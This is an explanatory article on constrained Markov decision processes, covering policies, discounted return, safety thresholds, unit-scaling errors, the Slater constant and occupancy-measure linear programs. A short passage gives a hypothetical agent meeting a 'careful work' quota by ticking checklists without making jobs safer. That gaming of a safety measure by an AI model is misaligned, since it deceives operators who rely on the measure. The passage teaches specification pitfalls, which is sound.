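# Safety limits and relaxed feasibility in constrained Markov decision processes

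## Markov decision processes, policies and expected return

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that collects as much reward as it can while keeping within stated limits. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) gives the example of wireless sensor networks, where average power consumption has a limit. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns its behavior from rewards, use CMDPs to express safety requirements. They often accept any behavior that violates a limit by no more than a small tolerance, which is called relaxed feasibility.

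The constrained model extends the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which has a reward and no limits. The MDP came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the standard description of reinforcement learning problems, including those in recent work on language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the basis of modern reasoning models, and *AgentRL* (2025), a framework for training language models on tasks with many turns, writes each task as an MDP. In *AgentRL*'s MDPs, the state combines the condition of the environment with the text so far, and one action is a complete sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces.

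### The parts of the model

Time in an MDP runs in steps. At each step the agent, meaning whoever or whatever makes the decisions, observes the current situation and picks an action. It then receives a reward and finds itself in a new situation. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, specify the model by six things:

- the set of states s, which are the situations the agent can be in;
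- the set of actions a;
- the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- the starting distribution ρ, which gives the probability of each possible first state;
- the reward r(s, a), a number the agent receives for taking action a in state s;
- the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

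*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its two states are a high and a low battery. With a low battery it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to its base and recharge. If it searches, the battery lasts with probability β and the robot earns its reward for the cans. With probability 1 − β the battery runs out and the reward is −3. Someone then has to rescue the robot and recharge it, so the next state is a high battery.

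The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that still affects the future. If the robot's motor wears out with use, for example, the state must record the wear as well as the battery level.

The reward, a single number at each step, has to express the agent's whole goal. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis says this is enough, because goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected total of one reward signal. They also warn that it is easy to choose the wrong signal. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and still lose the game. They advise rewarding the desired result and leaving the method to the agent. That advice is harder to follow when people also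 care about the method, as they usually do when safety is at stake.

### Policies

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and Π is the set of all policies. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action in every state, while a randomized policy leaves some choices to chance. The can-collecting robot might always recharge when its battery is low, or it might recharge 70 percent of the time and wait otherwise.

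An agent could also base its choice on everything that has happened so far. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes rules ranging from those that use the full history to deterministic rules that use only the current state, and explains why practitioners tend to prefer simpler rules. A rule that depends on history may need to store all of it. A randomized rule is hard to defend. For example, if the states are patients' health conditions and the actions are treatments, the treatment a patient receives depends partly on chance.

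### Expected discounted return

Each run of the process produces a stream of rewards. To compare streams, one needs to boil each of them down to a number, and the usual choice is the discounted total, or return:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward received now has a weight of 1. The same reward has a weight of 0.9 one step later, 0.81 two steps later and about 0.35 ten steps later.

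The return varies from run to run, since chance enters through the first state, the transitions and the choices of a randomized policy. The value of a policy, V_r, is the average of the return over all of this chance:

V_r = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the expected value when the first state is drawn from ρ and the actions are drawn from π. The subscript identifies the reward function, because a constrained model has more than one.

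Theory papers usually scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 at every step. In an ordinary MDP, as Grand-Clément notes, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to each does not change which policies are optimal, so rewards such as the robot's −3 can be moved into this range. The lowest possible total is then 0, from a reward of 0 at every step, and the highest is X = 1 + γ + γ² + …, from a reward of 1 at every step. Everything after the first term is γX, so X = 1 + γX, which gives X = 1/(1 − γ). Every policy's value therefore lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

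The real-world meaning of γ is less clear. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) offers one interpretation, in which the process ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.9, the process has a 10 percent chance of ending at each step and an expected life of 10 steps, which is shorter than the life of most machines. The same paper considers a process with hourly steps and a 70 percent chance of running for 20 years, for which γ is about 0.999998.

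In his lecture notes for a University of Alberta course, RL Theory's *1. Introductions*, Csaba Szepesvári admits that the discounted total may not faithfully represent the decision problem. He keeps it because the mathematics is simple and many of the results carry over to other objectives. He also derives how far ahead rewards still meaningfully affect the discounted total. With γ = 0.9, all the rewards after the first 44 steps together add less than 0.1.

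### An example with two actions

A machine that does the same kind of job at every step, either quickly or carefully, can be modelled as a Markov decision process with one state and two actions, fast and careful. Both actions lead back to the same state. A fast step earns a reward of 1, a careful step earns 0.4, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

An agent that is always fast collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that is always careful collects 0.4 at each step, for a total of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

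Now suppose the agent picks careful with probability p at every step. The expected reward of a single step is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.4, or 1 − 0.6p. This is the same at every step, so the discounted total is ten times as large:

V_r = 10 − 6p

| Probability of careful, p | V_r |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4 |

These are averages. At p = 0.5, a single run could have any total between 4 and 10, depending on its random choices, and the early choices affect the total most.

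The value drops steadily as p rises, so the best policy is p = 0 and the agent is never careful. We can see this without calculating future rewards because the agent's current action doesn't affect its later options. The robot with the low battery has a harder problem, because searching may earn a high reward at this step but leave the robot stranded at the next.

### Why a deterministic policy is enough

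The best policy in the example is deterministic. More generally, in every MDP with finitely many states and actions, a single deterministic policy achieves the highest possible value from every starting state. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no other policy does better, even if it is randomized or uses the whole history.

Suppose an agent knows the highest value attainable from each state. In the current state s, it can give each action a a score equal to the immediate reward r(s, a) plus γ times the average of the highest values of the possible next states. If the agent randomizes, it gets a weighted average of these scores, which is never larger than the highest score, so it may as well take the action with that score. Randomizing between actions that tie for the highest score neither helps nor hurts. Using the history does not help either, because under the Markov assumption the past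 has no bearing on what can follow from the current state.

In the two-action example V_r is a straight line in p, so its maximum is at one end. With more states the value can curve, but the maximum is still at an end. RL Theory's *2. The Fundamental Theorem* gives an example with two states. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, while the other gives 1/2 and moves the agent to the second state, where it receives 1/2 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, always staying is worth 10 and leaving at once is worth 5. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every step is worth about 5.45, well below the midpoint of 7.5, because the agent can never return once a toss sends it to the second state.

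All of this depends on having only one total to maximize. When a second total must reach a minimum, a deterministic policy may not be good enough, so Vaswani and colleagues allow randomized policies in the constrained problem.

### Planning and learning

How to find a good policy depends on what is known at the start. In planning, the transition probabilities and rewards are known. RL Theory treats planning as a computational problem, in which an algorithm takes the tables of probabilities and rewards as input and returns a policy. Checking every deterministic policy is impractical for all but tiny problems, since 50 states with 2 actions each already allow about 10¹⁵ policies.

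Value iteration, a classical planning method, avoids the enumeration. It starts from a guess for the value of every state, such as 0. Each round computes the score of every action as if the current guesses were correct, then replaces each state's guess with the highest score in that state. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, show that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, an initial guess of 0 is off by at most 10, and 44 rounds bring the error below 0.1.

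In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the transition probabilities. It has only samples, meaning records of which state followed which action. Chi and colleagues describe two common approaches:

- A model-based method estimates the probabilities first and then plans as if the estimates were correct. If an action led to a certain state in 87 of 100 trials, the estimated probability is 0.87.
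- A model-free method does not build the table. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state and adjusts it directly from experience.

Theorists often assume that samples come from a simulator, also called a generative model, which lets them try any action in any state as many times as they like. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealization and use it to find out how much data the problem needs under good conditions. Without a simulator, the agent must gather data by acting in the real environment or learn from a fixed set of old records. In clinical trials and autonomous systems, collecting new data can be expensive or dangerous.

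Estimates from samples contain errors, whatever the source of the samples. If the true probability of success in the 100 trials was 0.9, 87 successes would not be unusual. Theorists therefore ask a learning algorithm for a policy whose value is within a small amount ε of the best, rather than for the exact best policy, and work out how many samples that takes.

More data would not make the agent in the two-action example more careful. A planner finds p = 0 immediately, and a successful learner ends up at or near it, because each careful step lowers the reward by 0.6 and brings the agent nothing in return. The machine's operators may not want to trade carefulness against reward at all. They may want a minimum amount of careful work, however much reward speed earns, and the highest reward possible once that minimum is met. They then need a way to give the agent this minimum as a requirement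 rather than as a term in the reward.

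## Safety limits as extra reward functions with required minimums

A constrained Markov decision process expresses a safety limit with a second reward function. The agent maximizes the expected total of the main reward while keeping the expected total of the second at or above a required minimum. A model can have several of these extra functions, one for each safety limit.

### The constrained model

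A CMDP has all six parts of an MDP and adds two lists:

- the auxiliary rewards c₁, …, c_m, where c_i(s, a) is a number that measures how well action a in state s serves safety requirement i;
- the thresholds b₁, …, b_m, where b_i is the minimum for the expected total of c_i.

The complete model is the tuple (S, A, P, r, c₁, …, c_m, b₁, …, b_m, γ, ρ), where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) defines the model this way but calls the auxiliary rewards "utilities". Each auxiliary reward c_i has a value V_i, which is computed by replacing r with c_i in the formula for V_r.

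The problem is then to find the policy with the highest V_r among those with V_i ≥ b_i for every i from 1 to m. If the auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, each V_i has the same range as V_r, from 0 to 1/(1 − γ). Every policy therefore meets a threshold of 0, and no policy can meet a threshold above 1/(1 − γ).

A policy must meet each threshold separately. Exceeding one by a wide margin earns no credit and does not make up for falling short of another.

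In the two-action example, the operators set c = 1 for a careful step and c = 0 for a fast one, with a threshold of b = 6. An agent that picks careful with probability p at every step has V_c = 10p, so it needs 10p ≥ 6. The policy p = 0, which was best when only the main reward counted, has V_c = 0, which is below the threshold.

### From warehouses and networks to safe reinforcement learning

The constrained model is almost as old as the MDP. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces it to a chapter on constraints in a 1970 book by the operations researcher Cyrus Derman. In a typical problem from inventory management, a firm wants to minimize total cost while keeping shortages below a given number. In 1972 Derman and Arthur Veinott published *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, which gives an algorithm for minimizing long-run average cost under limits on how often the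 process visits each state and takes each action. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a 1996 paper by Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz, covers the discounted version, with one reward to maximize and minimums or maximums on others.

Telecommunications supplied many more problems of this kind. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together, which tolerate different delays and losses. In Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM) networks, a user could obtain a contract that guaranteed bounds on loss, delay and throughput for the duration of the connection. A network operator could then maximize one quantity while keeping the others within their bounds. According to *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, early users of CMDPs in this field maximized a network's throughput.

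Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, became the standard reference. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) credits the book with introducing the model, but Derman's chapter is 29 years older.

Researchers in reinforcement learning took up the idea soon afterwards. Peter Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001) limits the probability of reaching a fatal state. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without causing harm. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from the task, and released 18 simulated environments that separate the two. They wrote that CMDPs were already the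 de facto standard for describing which policies are acceptable.

Researchers have since applied CMDPs to language models. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) cite Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that tries to limit harmful answers while keeping a model helpful. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) still start from a CMDP, but they object that methods built on it limit only the expected total, so individual runs can be unsafe.

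### Minimums and maximums

Much of the safety literature uses an equivalent form that sets a maximum, usually written d, on a cost function instead of a minimum on an auxiliary reward.

Suppose c lies between 0 and 1, and define the cost k = 1 − c. At every step c and k add up to 1, so their discounted totals add up to 1/(1 − γ). This gives

V_k = 1/(1 − γ) − V_c.

The requirement V_c ≥ b therefore holds exactly when V_k ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − b. In the example, a fast step costs 1, a careful step costs 0, and the total cost may be at most 10 − 6 = 4. An agent with p = 0.7 has V_c = 7 and V_k = 3, so it satisfies both forms of the requirement. An agent with p = 0.5 has V_c = V_k = 5, so it violates both.

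Changing signs also works, since V_c ≥ b is the same condition as −V_c ≤ −b. Kallenberg converts a minimum into a maximum this way. Ding and colleagues do the reverse when they divide a budget among several users. They treat each user's negated consumption as a utility and the negated budget as its threshold. The drawback is that many theorems assume numbers between 0 and 1, and changing signs takes them out of that range.

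The conversion k = 1 − c works only if every run has the same total weight. If a robot falls over and the run ends after three steps, it collects little of either c or 1 − c, and the two totals no longer add up to 1/(1 − γ). The usual remedy is to add a final state where the process stays forever. The designer then has to decide whether time spent in that state counts as safe.

The letter c stands for something desirable in the paper by Vaswani and colleagues and for something harmful in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, so readers have to check the direction of the inequality before comparing results.

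Both forms together can keep a quantity within a range. To hold V_c between 6 and 8, the operators would use c with a threshold of 6 and 1 − c with a threshold of 2.

Ding and colleagues also use a shift that makes every threshold zero. They replace the auxiliary reward with

g = c − (1 − γ)b.

Subtracting (1 − γ)b at every step lowers the total by (1 − γ)b × 1/(1 − γ) = b, so V_g = V_c − b and the requirement V_c ≥ b becomes V_g ≥ 0. In the example, (1 − γ)b is 0.6, so a careful step gives 0.4 and a fast step gives −0.6. The total is V_g = 10 × (0.4p − 0.6(1 − p)) = 10p − 6, which matches V_c − b. Ignoring discounting, the requirement is met when there are at least three careful steps for every two fast ones.

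### Turning plain-language limits into numbers

People tend to state a safety requirement as a share of time, a maximum chance of disaster or a minimum level of service, and rarely as a discounted total.

A safety limit can require a behavior for a minimum share of the time. If the operators ask for careful work at least 60 percent of the time, the signal is an indicator that is 1 when the agent works carefully and 0 otherwise. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) uses such signals to control video game characters. In one of its tasks, an agent has to look at a marker 90 percent of the time and stay off forbidden terrain 99 percent of the time.

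The sum of the discount weights is Z = 1 + γ + … + γᵀ, where T is the last step. Dividing the discounted total of an indicator by Z gives a share between 0 and 1, so multiplying a required share by Z gives the threshold. For a process that never ends, Z is 1/(1 − γ). In the example, a share of 60 percent with γ = 0.9 therefore gives a threshold of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Discounting makes early steps count more toward this share. An agent that is careful for its first nine steps and fast forever after has V_c = 10 × (1 − 0.9⁹), or about 6.1, and meets the threshold. An agent that is fast for five steps and careful forever after has V_c = 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, and doesn't meet it. A policy that looks only at the current state can't switch like this when there is a single state, but it can if the state includes something that changes over time, such as the machine's age.

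Roy and colleagues avoid the problem in practice by averaging the indicator over all recorded steps with equal weight. They keep a discount factor below 1 only in the part of the program that predicts future totals, where it makes training more stable.

**Maximum probability of entering a terminal hazard.** Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. They assign a one-time cost of 1 when the process enters a hazardous state, which ends the run. The undiscounted total cost is 1 if an accident happens and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of an accident. To limit that probability to 5 percent, the cost form uses d = 0.05. The lower-bound form uses b = −0.05, with c equal to −1 on entering the hazard and 0 otherwise.

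This only works without discounting. If the plant has a 0.5 percent chance of exploding at every step, it will almost certainly explode eventually, and the chance that it does so within 100 steps is 39 percent. But with γ = 0.9, the expected discounted cost is 0.005/(1 − 0.9 × 0.995), about 0.048, which is within the limit of 0.05. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the discounted total as essentially the probability of failure. That is a fair approximation if failures tend to come early or γ is very close to 1, but it can be badly wrong for a plant that has to run for years.

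The safety signal can have its own discount factor. Geibel's 2001 paper combines a discounted reward with an undiscounted risk. This makes learning harder, and Geibel and Wysotzki warn that their algorithm may oscillate instead of settling on a policy. As a compromise, they suggest learning with the discounted risk but checking the undiscounted risk against the limit. They tried both versions on a six-by-six grid, where each move had a 0.21 probability of not going as intended and the risk limit was 0.13, and got the same policy. Runs on such a small grid are probably too short for discounting to matter much.

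V_i is an average over the starting distribution, so a low risk from common starting states can hide a high risk from rare ones. If 95 percent of runs have no risk and the other 5 percent have a 90 percent chance of an accident, the average risk is 4.5 percent and the limit holds. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore apply the limit separately to every starting state of interest.

If the hazard does not end the run, the same signal adds up to the number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected undiscounted number of unsafe steps. Limiting the expected number therefore also limits the probability, but it may be much stricter than necessary. A robot that strays into a forbidden area on one run in 100, and stays there for 30 steps each time, has a 0.01 probability of ever being unsafe but an expected 0.3 unsafe steps per run.

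Suppose a warehouse can ship up to 50 orders a day and has a minimum service level of 40 orders a day on average. The signal is the number of orders shipped that day divided by 50, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and the required average is 0.8. If each step is a day and γ = 0.99, the discount weights add up to 100, so the threshold is b = 0.8 × 100 = 80.

With this discount factor, a warehouse that opens in January could close for all of the following December and lose less than 1 from a possible total of 100. If every day of the first year counted equally, the closure would remove about 8.5 percent of that year's service. A seasonal business would need a discount factor much closer to 1, or a long-run average, which has no discounting.

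Service levels often refer to a share of demand, which an average of daily shares can misstate. If the warehouse fills all 10 orders on a quiet day and 45 of 90 on a busy day, the daily shares average 75 percent, but it has filled only 55 percent of the orders. To require that at least 95 percent of all orders be filled, the designer can set the signal to the number of orders filled minus 0.95 times the number received, with a threshold of 0. The expected total of this signal is at least 0 exactly when expected filled orders are at least 95 percent of expected demand, with both discounted in the same way.

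### Mixing up the units

The same requirement has different thresholds on different scales. The table shows the operators' limit on three common scales, for an agent that is equally careful at every step.

| Scale | Possible range | At least 60% careful | At most 40% fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | 0 to 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Total over an episode of 100 steps | 0 to 100 | 60 | 40 |
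| Normalized, or average per step | 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

An episode is a run with a fixed or natural end. Engineers often think in totals per episode, while a learning algorithm may use discounted totals. If a team enters its limit of 40 fast steps per episode as a limit on the discounted total, the limit has no effect, because no policy's discounted total can exceed 10. The mistake is easier to notice with a required minimum of 60, because no policy can reach it and the algorithm will never find an acceptable one.

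Kushwaha and colleagues make this kind of mistake. They multiply the expected discounted number of times a policy chooses each action in each state by 1 − γ, so that these numbers add up to 1. They then treat the sum of the costs weighted by these numbers as the ordinary discounted total, and compare it with the original limit d. In the two-action example, an agent that is always fast has a discounted cost of 10, which the factor reduces to 1. The agent then meets the limit of 4, as it would under every other policy. The correction is either to multiply the limit by 1 − γ as well, which gives 0.4, or to leave out the factor throughout.

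Changing the discount factor also changes how strict a threshold is. If someone raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 to make the agent plan further ahead but leaves b at 6, the maximum rises to 100 and the agent has to be careful only 6 percent of the time.

Comparing theoretical results requires the same care. Vaswani and colleagues point out that they cannot directly compare their bounds with those from earlier work that uses normalized values. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 on the normalized scale is an error of 1 on the discounted scale.

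### What the designer has to supply

The auxiliary rewards and thresholds are inputs to a constrained Markov decision process, so someone has to find a signal that measures the hazard and then choose a threshold for it.

The choice of signal matters more, because a policy can meet every threshold and still be dangerous if the signal leaves something out. In Geibel and Wysotzki's main experiment, a tank feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances, and the controller has to keep the tank's level and the concentrations of both substances within set ranges. They also consider a simpler version that limits only the level. A controller could meet that limit while sending the column a mixture with concentrations far outside the ranges set in the full version.

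A signal can also measure the wrong thing. If the machine in the two-action example records a step as careful whenever someone ticks a checklist, the agent could reach V_c = 6 through ticks alone, without making any job safer. Roy and colleagues warn that cost functions of arbitrary form can lead to unforeseen behavior, and recommend plain indicators partly for this reason. An indicator makes the threshold easy to interpret, but it can still record the wrong event.

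A common criticism of CMDPs is that they require more reward functions, which are hard to write correctly. They may therefore only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. Ray and colleagues reply that people can train cost functions from human feedback, just as they train reward functions. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do will make safety rules easier to reuse. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. This seems right for hazards that look the same in every task, but a learned cost function can still miss a danger that was absent from its training data.

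Some thresholds come from outside, such as from a law or a contract. Others are guesses, and a designer who uses an unfamiliar cost function may not know which values are realistic. Roy and colleagues describe a project in which researchers first had to train an agent without limits to see what range its costs fell in. Ding and colleagues add cases in which nobody knows the right threshold in advance, such as splitting a shared budget among many users.

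A threshold that is too low permits the harm it was meant to prevent, while one that is too high may be impossible to meet. Several thresholds can also conflict even when each is attainable by itself. Suppose the operators keep the requirement V_c ≥ 6 and a sales department adds a requirement of at least 5 for the discounted total of fast steps. A policy can easily meet either requirement alone, but not both, because together they need a total of 11 and the two discounted totals sum to exactly 10 under every policy.

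## The feasible policies and the best policy among them

The feasible policy set of a constrained Markov decision process contains every policy that meets all of the thresholds:

Π(b) = { π in Π : V_i ≥ b_i for every i }

Here b is the list of thresholds. An optimal constrained policy, π*, is a policy in Π(b) with the highest V_r, and V*(b) is that highest value. There can be more than one π*.

In the two-action example, an agent that picks careful with probability p has V_c = 10p and V_r = 10 − 6p. With a threshold of 6, every p from 0.6 to 1 is feasible. Since V_r falls as p rises, the best feasible policy has p = 0.6, which gives V_r = 6.4.

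### Empty sets and sets with no room to spare

Before looking for the best policy, a designer needs to know whether any policy is feasible. With a single limit, the designer can check this by solving an ordinary MDP. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes ignoring the main reward, finding the highest attainable V_c, and comparing it with the threshold. In the example, always being careful gives the highest V_c, which is 10.

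The difference between that maximum and the threshold is the Slater constant:

ζ = max V_c − b

In the example, ζ = 10 − 6 = 4. Other thresholds would give other values.

| Threshold b | Feasible policies | ζ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | p from 0.6 to 1 | 4 |
| 9 | p from 0.9 to 1 | 1 |
| 10 | p = 1 only | 0 |
| 11 | none | −1 |

If ζ is negative, the feasible set is empty. If ζ is zero, policies can reach the threshold but not exceed it, so any decrease in V_c makes a feasible policy infeasible. If ζ is positive, at least one policy exceeds the threshold and is therefore strictly feasible. With b = 6, the V_c of an agent that is always careful could fall by up to 4 and still meet the threshold.

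If a requirement fixes a total exactly, no policy can meet it with room to spare. To hold V_c at exactly 6, the operators would need both V_c ≥ 6 and −V_c ≥ −6. The policy p = 0.6 meets both, but any policy that exceeds one minimum falls short of the other. *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) points out that such pairs of constraints rule out strict feasibility, which some theorems about Lagrange multipliers (weights placed on the limits) assume.

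Checking several limits one at a time is not enough, because they can conflict. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, take each policy's smallest margin over all the limits and look for the policy where this margin is largest. With the sales department's conflicting requirement of at least 5 for fast steps, the best compromise is p = 0.55, which misses both thresholds by 0.5. If the department lowers its requirement to 4, only p = 0.6 qualifies, with a margin of 0. If it lowers the requirement to 2, p = 0.7 exceeds both thresholds by 1.

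Vaswani and colleagues describe the Slater constant as a measure of the size of the feasible region. The constant is in units of V_c, so it depends on how V_c is scaled. If the operators recorded a careful step as 0.5 instead of 1 and halved the threshold to 3, the same policies would qualify but ζ would drop from 4 to 2.

The Slater constant also differs from the margin of the safe policy an agent starts with. Zuo and Stradi study agents that must meet the limits in every run, even while learning, and that start with one known strictly feasible policy. Suppose such an agent tries the policy of always being fast, which falls 6 short of the threshold. Before each run, it can choose at random between this policy and the known one, as long as the average stays at 6 or more. If the known policy has a margin of 4, the agent can use the fast policy in 40 percent of runs. If the margin is only 0.5,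 it can do so in less than 8 percent. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm therefore first searches, without breaking the limits, for a policy with at least half of the largest possible margin, and uses that policy as its fallback from then on.

### Occupancy measures

With thousands of states, nobody can find π* by looking at a formula in p. The standard method describes a policy by how often it takes each action, and not by its probabilities. The occupancy measure μ gives, for each state and action, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state:

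μ(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

The example has only one state, so μ consists of two numbers, 10(1 − p) for fast and 10p for careful. They add up to 10 under every policy. Here and below, μ leaves out the factor of 1 − γ that Kushwaha and colleagues use, as Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum do in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*.

Taking action a in state s at step t adds γᵗ r(s, a) to the return. Grouping these contributions by state and action instead of by step gives

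V_r = Σ r(s, a) μ(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Replacing r with c_i gives V_i. Every value is therefore a weighted sum of the entries of μ, with the rewards as fixed weights, which makes it linear in μ. It also follows that two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward function.

A policy's value is generally not linear in its action probabilities. In RL Theory's example with two states, staying earns 1 per step and leaving earns 1/2 per step from then on. Choosing between them by coin toss at every step is worth less than the average of the two deterministic policies' values. The table gives the occupancy measure of four policies for γ = 0.9.

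| Policy | Stay in first state | Leave first state | Be in second state | V_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0.91 | 0.91 | 8.18 | 5.45 |
| Toss a coin once, before the run | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Suppose an agent tosses the coin once and then follows either "always stay" or "leave at once" throughout the run. This is a mixture policy, and its occupancy measure and value both lie exactly halfway between those of the two policies.

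### The linear program

Not every list of nonnegative numbers is the occupancy measure of a policy. An agent can only act in a state that it has reached, so the visits to each state have to balance:

Σ_a μ(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′)

The left side is the discounted number of visits to state s. On the right, ρ(s) is the probability of starting there, and the sum counts arrivals from all states, with a factor γ because each arrival comes one step later. In the last row of the table, for example, no run starts in the second state, so its discounted visits all come from arrivals and total 0.9 × (0.5 + 4.5) = 4.5.

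These equations are called flow constraints. Any nonnegative μ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy. Finding π* then becomes a linear program, meaning the maximization of a linear function under linear equations and inequalities. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write it in essentially this form:

- maximize Σ r(s, a) μ(s, a)
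- subject to the flow constraint for every state s,
- Σ c_i(s, a) μ(s, a) ≥ b_i for every i,
- and μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The example has two unknowns, μ(fast) and μ(careful). The flow constraint is μ(fast) + μ(careful) = 1 + 0.9 × (μ(fast) + μ(careful)), so they add up to 10. The program maximizes μ(fast) + 0.4 μ(careful) subject to μ(careful) ≥ 6. Moving one unit from careful to fast adds 0.6 to the objective, so the solution puts only the required 6 on careful and the remaining 4 on fast. This gives V_r = 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.4.

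To turn a solution back into a policy, one divides each entry by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_{a′} μ(s, a′)

In the example, the policy chooses careful with probability 6/10 = 0.6. If the total for a state is 0, the policy never goes there, so any action will do as long as the model is correct. If the real system does reach such a state, the linear program has not optimized an action for it, and the designer has to supply one.

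Tercan and Ozay test their methods on a pendulum with 2,500 states, 7 actions and 2 limits. Its linear program has 17,500 unknowns, 2,500 flow constraints and 2 inequalities for the limits. A test that involved solving the program again for 100 starting distributions took about 16 minutes.

The occupancy measures that satisfy the limits form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for processes that end after a fixed number of steps. Because the shape is convex, a mixture of two feasible policies is also feasible, and a solver that keeps improving V_r cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

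### How much randomness the best policy needs

The policies in Π use only the current state. Researchers call them stationary because the rule stays the same at every step. Remembering the past could conceivably help an agent meet a limit, for example by letting it track how careful it has already been.

Using history does not improve what a policy can achieve in expected totals. For any policy, dividing each entry of its occupancy measure by the total for that entry's state gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same V_r and V_i. The mixture policy in RL Theory's example has to remember its coin toss for the whole run. In expectation, it makes 5.5 visits to the first state and stays on 5 of them, so a stationary policy that stays with probability 5/5.5, or about 0.91, also earns 7.5.

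Policies with the same values can still produce very different runs. In the two-action example, a mixture policy could be careful throughout a run with probability 0.6 and fast throughout otherwise. It has V_c = 6 and V_r = 6.4, like the stationary policy with p = 0.6, but 40 percent of its runs contain no careful step.

The best policy may need randomness, though it doesn't need memory. The only deterministic policies in the example are always fast, which is infeasible, and always careful, which earns 4. Requiring a deterministic policy therefore reduces the best achievable reward from 6.4 to 4. That loss may be acceptable where a randomized rule is hard to defend, as in medicine. Finding the best deterministic policy is generally much harder, because the linear program no longer applies.

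However, the agent needs only a little randomness to act optimally. With K limits, some optimal policy has at most K randomizations, counting one for each action beyond the first that the policy uses in a state. With one limit, this policy takes a fixed action in every state except perhaps one, where it chooses randomly between two.

This follows from counting the constraints in the linear program. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more nonzero unknowns than constraints, not counting the requirement that unknowns be nonnegative. There is one flow constraint per state and one inequality per limit, so at most |S| + K entries of μ are nonzero, where |S| is the number of states. Each state that the agent visits has at least one nonzero entry, so if the agent visits every state, at most K are left for extra actions. The same bound holds if it never visits some states,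 because those states have no nonzero entries and their flow constraints can be left out of the count. The two-action example has one state and one limit, and its solution has two nonzero entries, 4 and 6.

A similar limit on the number of randomizations holds for some other objectives. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) replaces the average reward with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over one tail of the outcomes, and finds an optimal policy with at most one randomization.

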